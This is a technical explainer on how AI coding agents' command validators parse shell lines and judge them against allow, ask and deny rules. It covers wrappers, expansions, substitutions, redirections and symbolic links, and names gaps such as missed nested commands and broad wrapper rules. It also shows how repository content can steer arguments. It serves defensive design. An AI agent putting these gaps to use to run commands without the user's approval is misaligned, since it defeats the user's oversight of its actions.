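Codex uses `is_known_safe_command()` to decide whether it can trust a command without asking the user. The function accepts a script only if every command in the finished list is safe on its own. Codex also compares each command's argv with the configured rules. A rule's pattern is a list of words that must match the beginning of the argv exactly. OpenAI's *Rules* page gives the example of `["gh", "pr", "view"]`, which matches `gh pr view 7888` but not the same command with an option between `pr` and `view`. A rule can include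 examples that should and shouldn't match, and Codex tests these when it loads the rules file.

If the parser doesn't return a list, Codex applies the rules to the original three strings. The program's name is then `bash`, so a rule that allows `git add` can't approve a more complicated script that contains `git add`. An allow rule for the prefix `bash -lc` is risky because it matches every script that Codex couldn't split, whatever commands the script contains.

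### A three-command example

Suppose a user's rules allow `ls`, `grep` and `wc`, and require a prompt for `mkdir`. The agent proposes a line that lists a folder of recipes and counts the lines that contain a phrase:

`ls recipes && grep -rn "salt && pepper" recipes | wc -l`

The pipe binds more tightly than `&&`, so the tree contains a pipeline inside a list:

```
program
└── list
    ├── command          ls recipes
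    ├── &&
    └── pipeline
        ├── command      grep -rn "salt && pepper" recipes
        ├── |
        └── command      wc -l
```

Codex keeps the nodes it has yet to visit on a stack, from which it always takes the most recent addition. It therefore finds `wc` first, then `grep`, then `ls`, and sorts them by their position in the text. All the node types and operators are on its lists, and the second `&&` is part of a `string_content` node, so it causes no split. The result is three argvs:

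| Argv | Matching rule | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| `["ls", "recipes"]` | Allow `ls` | Allow |
| `["grep", "-rn", "salt && pepper", "recipes"]` | Allow `grep` | Allow |
| `["wc", "-l"]` | Allow `wc` | Allow |

The maximum of the three verdicts is allow, so the line runs without a prompt. Adding `&& mkdir reports` to the end would add a fourth argv with the verdict ask, so Codex would prompt for the whole line.

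When a user permanently approves a line containing several simple commands, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each command that needed approval, up to five per line, and none for the line as a whole. In Anthropic's example, approving `git status && npm test` saves a rule for `npm test` alone. That rule then applies whatever comes before the `&&`.

### Collecting commands anywhere in the tree

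Codex mostly avoids having to find nested commands by rejecting the syntax that can contain them. Other products search for commands at any depth.

OpenCode parses with tree-sitter-bash compiled to WebAssembly. A developer's test script for its bash tool calls `descendantsOfType("command")`, which returns every `command` node in the tree, however deeply nested. The script was part of a fix for a memory leak, which occurred because JavaScript doesn't automatically free trees in WebAssembly memory. OpenCode reports that 50,000 parses increased memory use from about 69 MB to 3.7 GB when the script discarded the trees without deleting them, but memory use stayed below 70 MB when it deleted each one.

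*Module bash_permissions*, the documentation for a Rust port of OpenCode's scan, describes the result as a list of permissions that the product needs to request. The scan looks for commands that match permission rules or touch directories outside the project. An approval must also cover a sensible range of similar commands, so a commit to OpenCode's *core* added a table of how many leading words identify each command. The code looks up the longest sequence of words first and shortens it until it finds an entry. If the table gave `git` the number 2, an approval of `git log --oneline` would cover `git log`. If a program isn't in the table, the code keeps all the words, so the approval stays narrow.

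Gemini CLI also walks the whole tree and collects commands from subshells, function bodies and substitutions. cc_toolgate, another checker built on tree-sitter-bash, returns the top-level commands with the operators between them, and lists the contents of any substitutions separately.

runok has a recursive function with separate code for each construct. Its documentation lists pipelines, subshells, negated commands, `for` loops, `case` statements and function definitions, among others. A developer added the code for subshells in February 2026, as fohte (2026), in *feat(rules): support command extraction from subshells*, describes. After the change, `(cmd1 && cmd2) | cmd3` yielded three commands. This design makes the supported syntax explicit, but every construct needs its own code, and the function has to escalate when it meets one that has none. A search through all descendants can't overlook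 a `command` node in this way. It may, however, collect commands that never run, such as those in the body of a function that the script defines but doesn't call.

runok extends the combination rule to its sandbox settings. If two commands on a line have different sandboxes, the line may write only to places that both permit, and it has network access only if both do. If no place satisfies both, runok changes an allow verdict to ask.

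### Why allow rules and deny rules need different walks

A missed command has different consequences for the two kinds of rule. A validator deciding whether to allow a line can guard against missed commands by stopping its analysis and withholding automatic approval. Codex can safely refuse to analyze the commands inside a loop because the worst result is an unnecessary prompt.

A validator that stops at syntax it can't approve may miss a command that a deny rule should block. Suppose an administrator denies `mkdir`, and the agent proposes a loop that makes three directories. The cautious pseudocode above stops at the loop and returns `ask`, so the user may approve a command that the administrator intended to block. To return `deny`, the validator has to look inside the loop and find `mkdir`. The walk must recognise everything it accepts under allow rules, but it also needs to find as many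 denied commands as possible, even in syntax it wouldn't approve.

A validator can do both by running two walks and taking the stricter result. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code runs a compound command without a prompt only if every part qualifies, but it applies a deny or ask rule if any part matches, including one inside a subshell, a substitution or a loop. A deny rule also matches a command with any variable assignment in front of it, while an allow rule matches only if the variable is on a list of harmless ones.

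Docker's documentation of shell permissions describes a sharper difference between how safe and destructive commands are matched. Compound commands and substitutions never match the list of safe commands, even if each part would match separately, but a destructive command in any part still counts. The allow side therefore needs little analysis, but users get prompts for lines such as `ls && pwd`.

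Finding every command matters most when a policy permits whatever it doesn't explicitly block. In Gemini CLI's code, Google (2025) describes a "default deny" mode for user-defined scripts, in which a command has to be on an allowlist, and a "default allow" mode for commands that the model calls directly. Under default allow, a command runs without a prompt if no rule mentions it, or if the syntax-tree walk misses it, even when it is on the block list.

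### Unwrapping commands that run other commands

Even a thorough walk of the syntax tree finds only one `command` node in `timeout 30 npm test`. The parser treats `timeout` as the program and the other three words as ordinary arguments, but `timeout` runs `npm test` and stops it if it is still running after 30 seconds. Programs like this are called wrappers, and a validator has to handle each one explicitly because the shell's syntax doesn't distinguish them from other programs.

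Unwrapping means finding where the inner command begins and checking it too. For `timeout`, `env` and `sudo`, the inner argv is what remains of the outer one after the wrapper's own options and values. The validator must distinguish options that take a value from those that don't. In `nice -n 10 npm test`, `10` belongs to `-n`, but code that skipped only words beginning with a hyphen would treat `10` as the program name. `env` also accepts assignments before the inner command, as in `env NODE_ENV=test npm test`.

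`bash -c` takes a complete script as a single argument. A second shell will parse that script, so the validator has to parse it too and check every command in it.

In runok, the user describes wrappers with patterns such as `sudo <cmd>` and `bash -c <cmd>`, where `<cmd>` marks the inner command. runok's *Wrapped Command Recursion* explains how the program judges the outer and inner commands and keeps the stricter verdict. Suppose the rules allow `sudo *` and `ls *` and deny `mkdir *`, and the agent proposes `sudo bash -c "ls recipes; mkdir reports"`:

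1. The rule for `sudo *` allows the outer command. The first pattern captures `bash -c "ls recipes; mkdir reports"`.
2. No rule mentions `bash`, so this level gets the default verdict, ask. The second pattern captures the script in quotation marks.
3. runok parses the script and finds two commands. The rules allow `ls recipes` and deny `mkdir reports`, so the script's verdict is deny.
4. Deny is stricter than the ask from step 2 and the allow from step 1, so runok blocks the line.

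When `<cmd>` captures several words, runok restores quotation marks where they are needed before it evaluates the inner command. For example, the argv of `timeout 30 grep "salt && pepper" recipes.txt` does not contain the quotation marks, so joining the inner command's words with spaces would give `grep salt && pepper recipes.txt`. A parser would find two commands in that text, although `timeout` starts only one. A validator can also avoid this problem by passing the inner argv directly to its rules as a list.

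Claude Code removes only some wrappers, and users can't change the set. Anthropic describes several treatments:

| Program | Treatment in Claude Code |
|---|---|
| `timeout`, `time`, `nice`, `nohup`, `stdbuf`, `command`, `builtin`, `noglob` | Removes the wrapper and matches rules against the inner command |
| `xargs` without options | Does the same |
| `watch`, `setsid`, `ionice`, `flock` | Prompts in the standard manual mode, even if a rule such as `watch *` matches |
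| `npx`, `docker exec`, `devbox run`, `mise exec`, `direnv exec` | Treats the runner as an ordinary program |

A broad allow rule is risky for the programs in the last row. A rule for `devbox run *` approves any command after `run`, so Anthropic recommends a separate rule for each inner command, such as `devbox run npm test`. `xargs` adds words from its input to the inner command's arguments, so the text contains only the beginning of the argv. The validator must therefore approve the inner command only if it is acceptable with any arguments that follow.

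Removing a wrapper, as Claude Code does, is reasonable when the wrapper barely changes what the inner program can do. For example, `timeout` only limits how long `npm test` runs. But `sudo` usually runs the inner program with an administrator's powers, so approval of `npm test` shouldn't extend to `sudo npm test`. For `sudo`, the validator should judge the outer and inner commands separately and apply the stricter verdict, as runok does.

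Wrappers can contain other wrappers, so the recursion needs a limit. runok stops with an error after ten levels, and the program that called it must escalate when it receives this error. When a pattern could split a command in more than one place, runok tries every possible inner command and keeps the strictest verdict.

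## What does a validator do with text that the shell will rewrite?

A validator checks the words in the syntax tree, but the shell rewrites some of those words before it starts a program. In `grep "$ITEM" recipes.txt`, the tree contains `$ITEM`, but `grep` receives `salt` if that is the variable's value.

The validator's list of simple commands can match bash's exactly and still lack the string that `grep` will search for, because both lists hold unexpanded words. This doesn't matter if a rule allows `grep` with any arguments, but if the rule allows only certain arguments, the validator has to work out the string or escalate.

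### Why a parser can't expand the words itself

Expansion needs information that isn't in the text. Greenberg and Blatt (2019), in *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell*, present Smoosh, a mathematical model of the shell that also runs as a working shell. They tested it alongside seven other shells, including bash, and it conformed most closely to the POSIX standard. Smoosh's rules describe expansion as a series of steps of this form:

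σ, *es* → σ′, *b*, *es*′

Here σ is the state of the shell before the step, *es* stands for the partly expanded words, and *b* records whether the step ran a command substitution. The primed symbols are the state and the words after the step. A parser can supply the initial words, but not σ, which includes the shell's variables, functions, options and working directory, and the exit status of the last command. Some steps also need the operating system, for example to list the files in a directory. The same text can therefore produce different arguments on two machines, or on one machine at different times.

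Expansion can have side effects, so the new state σ′ can differ from σ. In one of Greenberg and Blatt's examples, `y` is 42, `x` is 5 and the command is `echo $((y += x))`. The command prints 47 and leaves `y` at 47. Most policies would treat `echo` as harmless, but this command changes a variable that later commands may use.

Command substitution has larger effects because it runs programs. In Smoosh, it works like this:

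1. The shell creates a pipe, a channel with one end for writing and one for reading.
2. It starts a copy of itself, which runs the inner command and writes the output to the pipe.
3. The original shell reads the pipe to the end and removes any line breaks at the end of the text.
4. It waits for the inner command to finish, records the exit status and puts the text into the outer command's word.

The shell has to expand a command's words before it can run the command, and to expand them it may have to run another command. If a validator used a shell to find out what `$(...)` expands to, it would run the command inside before anyone had approved it.

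### The order in which bash expands words

Bash expands text in five stages, according to GNU's *3.5 Shell Expansions*. Brace expansion comes first. In the second stage, bash works from left to right, performing tilde, parameter and arithmetic expansion, command substitution and, on systems that support it, process substitution. Word splitting, filename expansion and quote removal follow in that order. POSIX has only the last four stages, because brace expansion is an addition in bash and some other shells.

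| Stage | Kind | Example | tree-sitter-bash | bashlex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brace expansion | `{salt,pepper}.txt` | `brace_expression` for number ranges such as `{1..3}`, plain words for lists | `word` |
| 2 | Tilde expansion | `~/recipes` | `word` | `tilde` inside a `word` |
| 2 | Parameter expansion | `$ITEM`, `${ITEM:-salt}` | `simple_expansion`, `expansion` | `parameter` |
| 2 | Arithmetic expansion | `$((2 + 3))` | `arithmetic_expansion` | None, raises `NotImplementedError` |
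| 2 | Command substitution | `$(date)` | `command_substitution` | `commandsubstitution` |
| 2 | Process substitution | `<(sort salt.txt)` | `process_substitution` | `processsubstitution` |
| 3 | Word splitting | An unquoted `$ITEM` | None | None |
| 4 | Filename expansion | `*.txt` | `word` | `word` |
| 5 | Quote removal | `"salt"` | Quotes still present | Quotes already gone |

Several kinds of shell expansion have no node type of their own in one or both parsers, so a validator can't exclude them with a list of accepted node types alone. If it accepts `word` nodes, it must also search the text of unquoted words for braces, tildes and pattern characters.

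**Brace expansion** depends only on the text, so a validator can calculate the result exactly. For example, `wc -l {salt,pepper}.txt` always becomes `wc -l salt.txt pepper.txt`. Bash expands braces before variables, so if `N` is 3, `echo {1..$N}` prints `{1..3}` rather than three numbers.

**Tilde expansion** replaces an unquoted `~` at the start of a word with a home directory. Bash takes the directory from the variable `HOME`, or from the current user's account if `HOME` is unset, as Effective Shell's *understanding shell expansion* explains. A validator can calculate the path if it knows the shell's starting environment and no earlier command on the line changes `HOME`.

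**Parameter expansion** replaces a variable with its value, which may come from the environment or from an earlier command. The plain form `$ITEM` only reads the variable, but the form with braces can do more. Sitting Duck's *Bash Node Types*, part of the documentation for a code-analysis tool, lists these variants:

| Form | Result |
|---|---|
| `${#ITEM}` | The length of the value |
| `${ITEM:-salt}` | The value, or `salt` if there is none |
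| `${ITEM:=salt}` | The same, but also assigns `salt` to `ITEM` if there was no value |
| `${ITEM:?error}` | The value, or an error if there is none |

All four have the node type `expansion` in tree-sitter-bash, so a validator has to check the operator inside the braces to distinguish reading from assigning. It also has to search the default value for nested commands, since `echo "${ITEM:-$(date)}"` runs `date` when `ITEM` is empty.

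**Arithmetic expansion** produces a number, but the expression can also assign to variables, as in Greenberg and Blatt's example. If a variable's value isn't already a number, bash evaluates it as a further expression, so a validator can predict the effects only if it knows what the variables contain. Bash also evaluates arithmetic outside `$((...))` when a command assigns to a variable that bash treats as an integer, and the tree then shows an ordinary assignment. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.250 to v2.1.251 Key Updates* (2026) reports that Claude Code used to approve some of these assignments automatically. Since version 2.1.251, released on 28 August 2026, it has prompted the user for approval.

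With **command substitution**, unlike a plain variable, the tree contains every simple command between the brackets. A validator can check them all, but it can't know what they will print.

**Process substitution** also runs a nested command, but gives the outer program a filename in place of the output. `diff <(sort salt.txt) <(sort pepper.txt)` compares the sorted contents of two files. Bash starts both `sort` commands and replaces each `<(...)` with a path such as `/dev/fd/63`, from which `diff` reads the output. A validator has to check all three commands. The outer argv is more predictable than with command substitution, because each process substitution supplies a single path that the shell chooses, but the contents the outer program will read from that path are still unknown.

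**Word splitting** applies to the results of unquoted expansions. In another of Greenberg and Blatt's examples, `x` contains `a b`. The command `ls $x` lists the files `a` and `b`, while `ls "$x"` looks for a single file named `a b`. If an unquoted variable is empty, the argument disappears and the next one takes its place. A variable in double quotes always yields exactly one argument, except for forms such as `"$@"` and `"${name[@]}"`, which stand for whole lists. A tree-sitter validator can recognise the safe case by checking that the expansion is inside a `string` node. Bash decides where to split by consulting the variable `IFS`, and Anthropic lists it with `PATH`, the variable that determines where the shell looks for programs, among the special variables that make Claude Code prompt when a command changes them. (Zsh has different rules and by default doesn't split unquoted variables.)

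**Filename expansion** replaces a pattern such as `*.txt` with the names of matching files. A validator could list the directory itself, but the files might change before the shell runs the command. For example, in `mkdir reports && ls -d r*`, the first command creates a match for the second. A program can also mistake a matching filename for an option if the name begins with a hyphen. Claude Code runs `ls *.ts` and `wc -l src/*.py` without a prompt because no option of `ls` or `wc` can do harm. It prompts for an unquoted pattern after `find`, `sort`, `sed` or `git`, which have options that write files or run programs.

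**Quote removal** deletes the quotation marks in the original text but keeps any that came from an expansion. A validator built on tree-sitter-bash has to imitate this step, and may do so incompletely. For example, bash interprets codes such as `\t` inside `$'...'`. The Rust library agent-shell-parser removes the outer marks from this form of quoting but leaves the codes as they are, so for `$'salt\tpepper'` it returns a backslash and a `t` where the program would receive a tab. This is harmless if a rule ignores the argument, but a rule that compares the whole argument would test the wrong string.

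The shell identifies operators before it expands anything, so an `&&` that comes from a variable is ordinary text. If `ITEM` contains `salt && pepper`, then `echo $ITEM` prints those words and doesn't try to run a program called `pepper`. A validator can therefore still use the tree's list of simple commands when some arguments are unknown. The list isn't enough when the program's name comes from an expansion, or when the program treats its arguments as shell code, as `bash -c` does.

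### One command, four strategies

Products deal with the unknown words in four main ways, and a harmless command shows the differences. It counts the lines in every file that git lists for a project:

`wc -l $(git ls-files)`

Tree-sitter-bash produces this tree:

```
program
└── command
    ├── name: command_name
    │   └── word                            wc
    ├── argument: word                      -l
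    └── argument: command_substitution      $(git ls-files)
        ├── $(
        ├── command
        │   ├── name: command_name
        │   │   └── word                    git
        │   └── argument: word              ls-files
        └── )
```

Suppose the project contains two files, `notes.txt` and `salt list.txt`. Git prints one name per line, and the shell splits the output at spaces as well as line breaks, so the argv of `wc` has five strings: `wc`, `-l`, `notes.txt`, `salt` and `list.txt`. Only `wc` and `-l` are in the tree as arguments of `wc`. Quoting the substitution wouldn't help, because `wc` would then look for a single file with a line break in its name.

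In what follows, the user's rules allow `git ls-files` and allow `wc` with any arguments.

### Refusing every expansion

Codex treats any script that it can't split into separate commands as a single `bash` call. OpenAI lists filename patterns, variables and substitutions among the features that prevent splitting. Codex can't split the example, so the rules for `wc` and `git ls-files` don't match. The command therefore doesn't get permission to run outside the sandbox, and whether the user sees a prompt depends on the approval and sandbox settings.

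The best reason to refuse text that the shell will rewrite is that the validator then has almost nothing to predict. If every word is plain, the words in the tree are the words the program receives, apart from quotation marks and backslashes. The validator doesn't have to model variables, directories or other programs' output. The code is short enough to review, and a mistake in the list of accepted features usually causes only an extra prompt.

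The drawback is that the accepted subset excludes a large share of ordinary shell usage. An agent can often adapt by running `git ls-files`, reading the names and then proposing `wc -l notes.txt "salt list.txt"`. Both commands contain only plain words and match the rules, and the second correctly counts the lines in the file with a space in its name, which the original command didn't. This works for two files but not for ten thousand. Refusing a command also leaves its inner command unexamined, so the validator must still walk the syntax tree separately to apply deny rules. Li's checker, ShellPlan, also accepts only a strict subset but expands words itself.

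### Descending into substitutions

runok and PraisonAI look inside the brackets and judge the nested commands as well as the outer one. For the example, a validator of this kind makes two comparisons:

| Command | Matching rule | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| `git ls-files` | Allow `git ls-files` | Allow |
| `wc -l $(git ls-files)` | Allow `wc` with any arguments | Allow |

Both verdicts are allow, so the line runs without a prompt.

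Descending into substitutions helps enforce deny rules as well as allow rules. Before PraisonAI did this, a rule against a program didn't match when the program was inside a substitution, and the same rule wrongly blocked single-quoted text that looked like a substitution. PraisonAI's parser now extracts commands from `$(...)` and from backticks, the older syntax for substitution, even inside double quotes. It ignores them inside single quotes, where bash doesn't expand anything. For example, it extracts `echo` and `date` from `echo "$(date)"`, but only `echo` from `echo '$(date)'`.

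runok's documentation for version 0.2.0 presents descent as an advantage over Claude Code, which it describes as not inspecting substitutions. That comparison is out of date for deny and ask rules, which in Claude Code now reach commands inside a substitution.

The second row of the table shows a weakness, because the validator approved `wc` without knowing most of its arguments. That was reasonable for `wc`, but the fact that `git ls-files` was harmless doesn't justify the approval.

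### Why approving the inner command isn't enough

A verdict on the inner command covers only what that command does while it runs. The shell then inserts its output into another command, where the output can have effects that the verdict didn't cover. In `mkdir $(cat names.txt)`, a policy might well allow `cat names.txt` because it only reads a file, but the file's contents determine how many directories `mkdir` makes and where. If the file came with a stranger's repository, the stranger controls the arguments to `mkdir`.

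The output of an unquoted substitution can also supply options, as filename patterns can, because any word that begins with a hyphen may change what the outer program does. A validator should approve the outer command only if the policy would accept that program with any arguments in that position. The same condition applies to `xargs`, which also adds arguments that aren't in the text. `wc` meets the condition because its options affect only what it reads and prints, but `mkdir` doesn't if the policy limits where the agent may create directories.

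Some ways of writing a command limit what the shell can turn it into. Double quotes guarantee a single argument. A fixed beginning, as in `"recipes/$(cat name.txt)"`, prevents the argument from being an option, although the rest of the path may still lead out of the folder. Many programs also treat everything after `--` as operands, so in `wc -l -- $(git ls-files)` none of the filenames can act as an option. A validator can take these forms into account, but it needs to know which programs accept `--`.

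Even a quoted argument can carry information somewhere it shouldn't go. In `git commit -m "$(cat notes.txt)"`, the inner command reads a file and the outer one records its contents in the project's history. A user who allowed both commands may not have meant to allow this combination, and a validator that checks `cat` and `git commit` separately can't detect it.

### Tracking values and inserting placeholders

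Claude Code's newer validator tries to track what variables contain, according to finisky's reading of the code. When a line assigns a literal value to a variable and later uses that variable, the validator can substitute the value into the argv. For `FOLDER=recipes && ls "$FOLDER"`, it can derive `["ls", "recipes"]`, which is what `ls` will receive.

When a variable's value comes from a command substitution, the validator can't determine it and uses a placeholder. In finisky's example, a line stores the output of `date` in the variable `NOW` and then passes `"$NOW"` to `jq`, a program that processes structured data. The validator records the value as `__CMDSUB_OUTPUT__`. It can then continue with one argument in the argv marked as unknown instead of rejecting the whole line.

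Applied to the line-counting example, this approach produces two lists:

```
["git", "ls-files"]
["wc", "-l", <unknown output>]
```

In finisky's example the variable is in double quotes, so the placeholder stands for one argument. The substitution here is unquoted, so the placeholder would have to stand for any number of arguments, including none. The validator can still return allow if its rule permits `wc` with any arguments. If the rule permits only particular files, the validator should ask, because the placeholder can't match a filename.

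Tracking has to follow the shell's control flow. Consider this line:

`ls drafts || FOLDER=recipes; ls "$FOLDER"`

Bash runs the assignment only if `ls drafts` fails. If `drafts` exists, `FOLDER` keeps its previous value, but a tracker that read from left to right and recorded every assignment would always treat the last command as `ls recipes`. Claude Code's validator avoids this error by resetting its record of variables at `||`, `|` and `&`. `||` makes the next command conditional, while `|` and `&` start commands in separate copies of the shell, whose variables don't carry over to the original. The record continues across `&&` and `;`. A tracked value is reliable only if the assignment always runs before the command that uses it and nothing changes the variable in between.

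In Smoosh, as in POSIX, the shell expands a simple command's arguments before it carries out the assignments in front of them. In `ITEM=salt grep "$ITEM" recipes.txt`, `grep` therefore searches for the old value of `ITEM`, not `salt`. A tracker that applied the assignment first would derive the wrong argv.

Agents often save a value in one part of a line and use it in another. A validator that tracks variables in simple cases can check these commands without guessing or prompting the user. But a faulty tracker can produce a complete argv that is wrong, with no sign of the error, whereas a validator that refuses variables at least registers that an argument is missing. The risk grows as the tracker models more of the shell's behaviour, because it has more places to differ from bash, including expansions that assign values as a side effect.

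It is also unclear how much the tracked values affect users' own rules. According to Anthropic's documentation, Bash rules match the text of the command, so a rule for `curl` with a particular web address won't match if the line stores that address in a variable first. Either the tracked values serve only Claude Code's built-in safety checks, or the design has changed since finisky examined it in April 2026.

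### Rewriting the command before parsing

The fourth strategy tries to simplify the text before parsing it. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that converts a command to a normal form by applying a fixed series of rewriting rules in a single pass. The rules remove wrappers such as `sh -c`, standardise quotation marks and escapes, and decode some disguised text, all without running any program. The system then parses the result with bashlex.

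Converting commands to a standard form lets a validator use the same checks for different spellings. For example, `bash -c "ls recipes"` and `"ls" recipes` both contain the simple command `ls recipes`. Without this conversion, every later check has to anticipate the different spellings, which is what made regular expressions unreliable.

CARE calculates a risk score between 0 and 1 instead of applying a user's allow rules. The score combines four signals: the kind of program, the paths in the command, matches with a list of risky patterns, and the structure of the tree. The first three each count for 30% and structure for 10%. With the default settings, CARE allows a command that scores below 0.15 and denies one that scores 0.35 or more. For a score in between, CARE issues a warning, which it can pass to a language model for a decision.

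The line-counting command is already in its simplest form, so the rewriting leaves it alone. Bashlex finds the substitution, for which the structural score is 0.30. If CARE classes `wc` as a read-only program, like `cat` and `grep`, and no path or pattern raises the risk, the calculation is:

score = 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.03

CARE allows the command. If `wc` were missing from its list of programs, the first signal would be 0.35 and the total 0.135, still just below the limit. In strict mode, where the limit is 0.10, that total would trigger a warning. The substitution itself adds only 0.03 in either case, and substitutions nested two or more deep add 0.06, so the verdict depends mainly on the programs, paths and patterns in the text.

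Rewriting can't supply the missing filenames. CARE may expand `~` and resolve symbolic links, because it has the home directory's path and can read some file metadata. But getting the output of `git ls-files` requires running `git`, which CARE doesn't do. The normal form therefore still contains `$(git ls-files)`, and the path check covers only paths that appear in the text.

Rewriting also adds another interpretation of the command. CARE assesses the rewritten command *ĉ*, but the shell receives the original *c*. A rewriting rule that treated single quotes like double quotes would turn the harmless text in `echo '$(date)'` into a substitution and slightly raise the command's risk score. The opposite mistake could remove a command that bash will run. Liu and colleagues limit this risk by keeping the original tokens beside the rewritten ones, so that later checks can search both. They describe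 their aim as limited normalisation, not a full recovery of the command's meaning.

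## How are redirections, here-documents and assignments checked?

A command can write a file even when the policy allows its program and every argument. Suppose a user has approved `npm test`, and the agent wants to keep the results in a log:

`npm test > test.log`

Redirecting output to `test.log` leaves the argv as `["npm", "test"]`, because the shell opens the file itself before it starts `npm`. According to GNU's manual, `>` creates the file if it doesn't exist and empties it if it does. `sort notes.txt > notes.txt` therefore leaves an empty file, since the shell empties `notes.txt` before `sort` starts reading it.

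A validator that judges only argv would approve a command whether its output is redirected to a log or to any other file. With a redirection, even `echo`, which only prints its arguments, can put chosen text into any file the user may write to. The validator therefore needs a separate verdict for each file the shell opens, and should combine those verdicts with the ones on the simple commands by taking the strictest.

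### Where each parser puts the redirection

Tree-sitter-bash wraps the whole command in another node:

```
program
└── redirected_statement
    ├── body: command                npm test
    └── redirect: file_redirect
        ├── >
        └── destination: word        test.log
```

A walk that collects only `command` nodes gets the same list from this tree as from plain `npm test`. Bashlex lists the redirection among the command's own parts. Its test code, which Snyk reproduces, builds a `command` node from a flat list of parts. A validator that forms the argv from the `word` parts also loses the redirection unless it handles the `redirect` parts in the same pass. Tests in *rable 0.2.0*, the documentation for the newer Rust parser, show the same arrangement.

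Bash accepts a redirection before, between or after the words of a simple command, so `> test.log npm test` does the same as `npm test > test.log`. Oil Shell's *Results for redirect-command.test.sh* also covers redirections attached to `if` blocks and function bodies, and a redirection with no command, which still creates a file. A validator should therefore search the whole tree for redirection nodes.

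A validator should also check that each redirection has exactly one target. Bash takes one word as the filename and treats the next as an argument to the program, but in the faulty tree that wrefactor reported, a single `file_redirect` node has two `destination` children. If the validator accepts such a node, the argv it checks may be missing an argument, so the safe response is to escalate.

The operator determines what happens to the target. A file descriptor in the table is a number that a program uses for an open file or stream: 0 for input, 1 for output and 2 for error messages.

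| Redirection | Effect |
|---|---|
| `> test.log` | Creates or empties the file, then writes output to it |
| `>> test.log` | Creates the file if necessary and adds output at the end |
| `>\| test.log` | Does the same as `>`, even if the user has set bash to protect existing files |
| `&> test.log` | Writes both output and error messages to the file |
| `< list.txt` | Reads input from the file |
| `<> list.txt` | Opens the file for reading and writing, and creates it if necessary |
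| `2>&1` | Sends error messages wherever output currently goes, without opening a file |

Code that treats every operator beginning with `<` as read-only would misclassify `<>`, which also opens the file for writing. The operator `>&` copies a descriptor if a number follows and writes to a file if a name follows. If a variable follows, the command's text doesn't show which it will do.

### Which targets to allow

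The simplest policy, which Codex's word-only parser follows, is to refuse every output redirection. This needs no knowledge of the file system, but it also blocks `2>&1` and `2>/dev/null`, which agents often add to capture or discard error messages and which don't change any files. *Permission Rules* describes a milder policy for the coding agent CodeBuddy, in which a command with a redirection can match an allow rule only if the rule contains the exact command. A user can therefore approve `npm test > test.log`, but a wildcard rule for `npm` doesn't cover it.

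A second policy allows `/dev/null`, which discards whatever a program writes to it, and descriptor copies such as `2>&1`. This removes many needless prompts without allowing a write to any real file. The validator should compare the whole name, because bash opens a network connection when it redirects to or from some other names under `/dev`.

A third policy is a list of permitted destinations. *safecmd*, a Python library that checks shell commands before running them, ships with three: `./` (the current directory), `/dev/null` and `/tmp`. Users can change the list permanently or for a single call. safecmd's parsing module, documented in *Bashxtract API*, returns the program's argv and a separate list of operators and destinations. For `cat > a > b`, the second list correctly includes both `a` and `b`, because bash creates both files even though only `b` receives the output. If any destination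 fails the check, safecmd raises an exception and runs nothing.

safecmd also applies the list to some filenames inside the argv. `npm test | tee test.log` writes the same log as the redirection, but here `test.log` is an ordinary argument to `tee`, a program that copies its input to a file and to the screen. The default configuration of *safecmd* records where `tee`, `cp`, `mv` and `curl` take their output files, so one function can check destinations of both kinds. The method works only for programs in the configuration, and each entry has to cover every way in which its program accepts an output file.

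According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks the target of an output redirection against the rules for the model's direct file edits, so a rule such as `git commit *` allows the command but not the redirection's target. Claude Code has checked input redirections against the rules for reading since version 2.1.257, and has checked the files that `tee` writes since 2.1.269. The input check is useful because a rule about a program's arguments can't protect `notes.txt` in `wc -l < notes.txt`, where the filename isn't in the argv.

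For a project in `/home/ana/app`, and assuming that the policy allows `npm test`, the policies give these results:

| Policy | `npm test 2>/dev/null` | `npm test > test.log` | `npm test > /home/ana/test.log` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse all | Escalate | Escalate | Escalate |
| Only `/dev/null` | Allow | Escalate | Escalate |
| safecmd's default destinations | Allow | Allow | Refuse |
| Claude Code's file rules | Allow | Same as an edit to the file | Same as an edit to the file |

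The destination list handles the log file best, since it needs neither a prompt nor a rule for that file. But `./` covers `package.json` as well as `test.log`, and `package.json` determines what `npm test` runs. This matters less if the agent is already allowed to edit the project freely. Otherwise the list needs exceptions for files that affect later commands. Claude Code has a set of protected paths, including the `.git` directory, where git keeps its settings and hooks.

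*agent-code-lib*, a Rust library for building agents, takes the opposite approach and reports redirections to a few system locations such as `/etc/` and `/usr/`. A list of forbidden locations can't include every file worth protecting. The library also searches for these locations in the text of the whole `redirected_statement` node, which includes the command, so it would report `wc -l /etc/hosts > count.txt` as a suspicious redirection, although the command only reads the system file and writes its count into the project.

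### What a path check has to resolve

To compare a target with a list, the validator has to work out which file the shell will open. In outline:

```
function check_target(word, cwd, rules):
    if word contains an expansion or a filename pattern:
        return ASK
    if word is a relative path and cwd is unknown:
        return ASK

    requested = absolute_path(cwd, word)
    actual    = follow_links(cwd, word)

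    if rules deny requested or actual:   return DENY
    if rules allow requested and actual: return ALLOW
    return ASK
```

Here `cwd` is the working directory when the shell opens the file. An earlier command on the line may have changed it. `cd reports && npm test > test.log` writes to `reports/test.log`, so a validator that used the starting directory would check the wrong path. Claude Code prompts when it can't determine which directory applies after a `cd`, unless the only target is `/dev/null`, which is the same file from any directory.

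A path can also contain `..`, which refers to the parent directory. safecmd converts each target to an absolute path without `..` before comparing it with the list, so a path that begins inside the project but leads out of it doesn't match `./`. The comparison must match whole directory names, or a rule for `/tmp` would also match `/tmpfiles`.

If a path contains a symbolic link, a file-system entry that points to another location, the validator has to use the operating system to find where the link leads, because cleaning up the path's text won't reveal it. Git can store links, so a stranger's repository might include a `test.log` that points to a file outside the project. The validator must resolve links before removing any `..`, because a `..` after a link leads to the parent of the directory that the link points to. If the file doesn't exist yet, the validator can resolve the directory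 that will contain it.

For links, Anthropic checks both the requested path and the file it resolves to. An allow rule applies only if it matches both, whereas a deny rule applies if it matches either. A link inside an allowed directory therefore can't extend the permission to a file elsewhere. The link may still change between the check and the command, and only a check made when the file is opened can rule that out.

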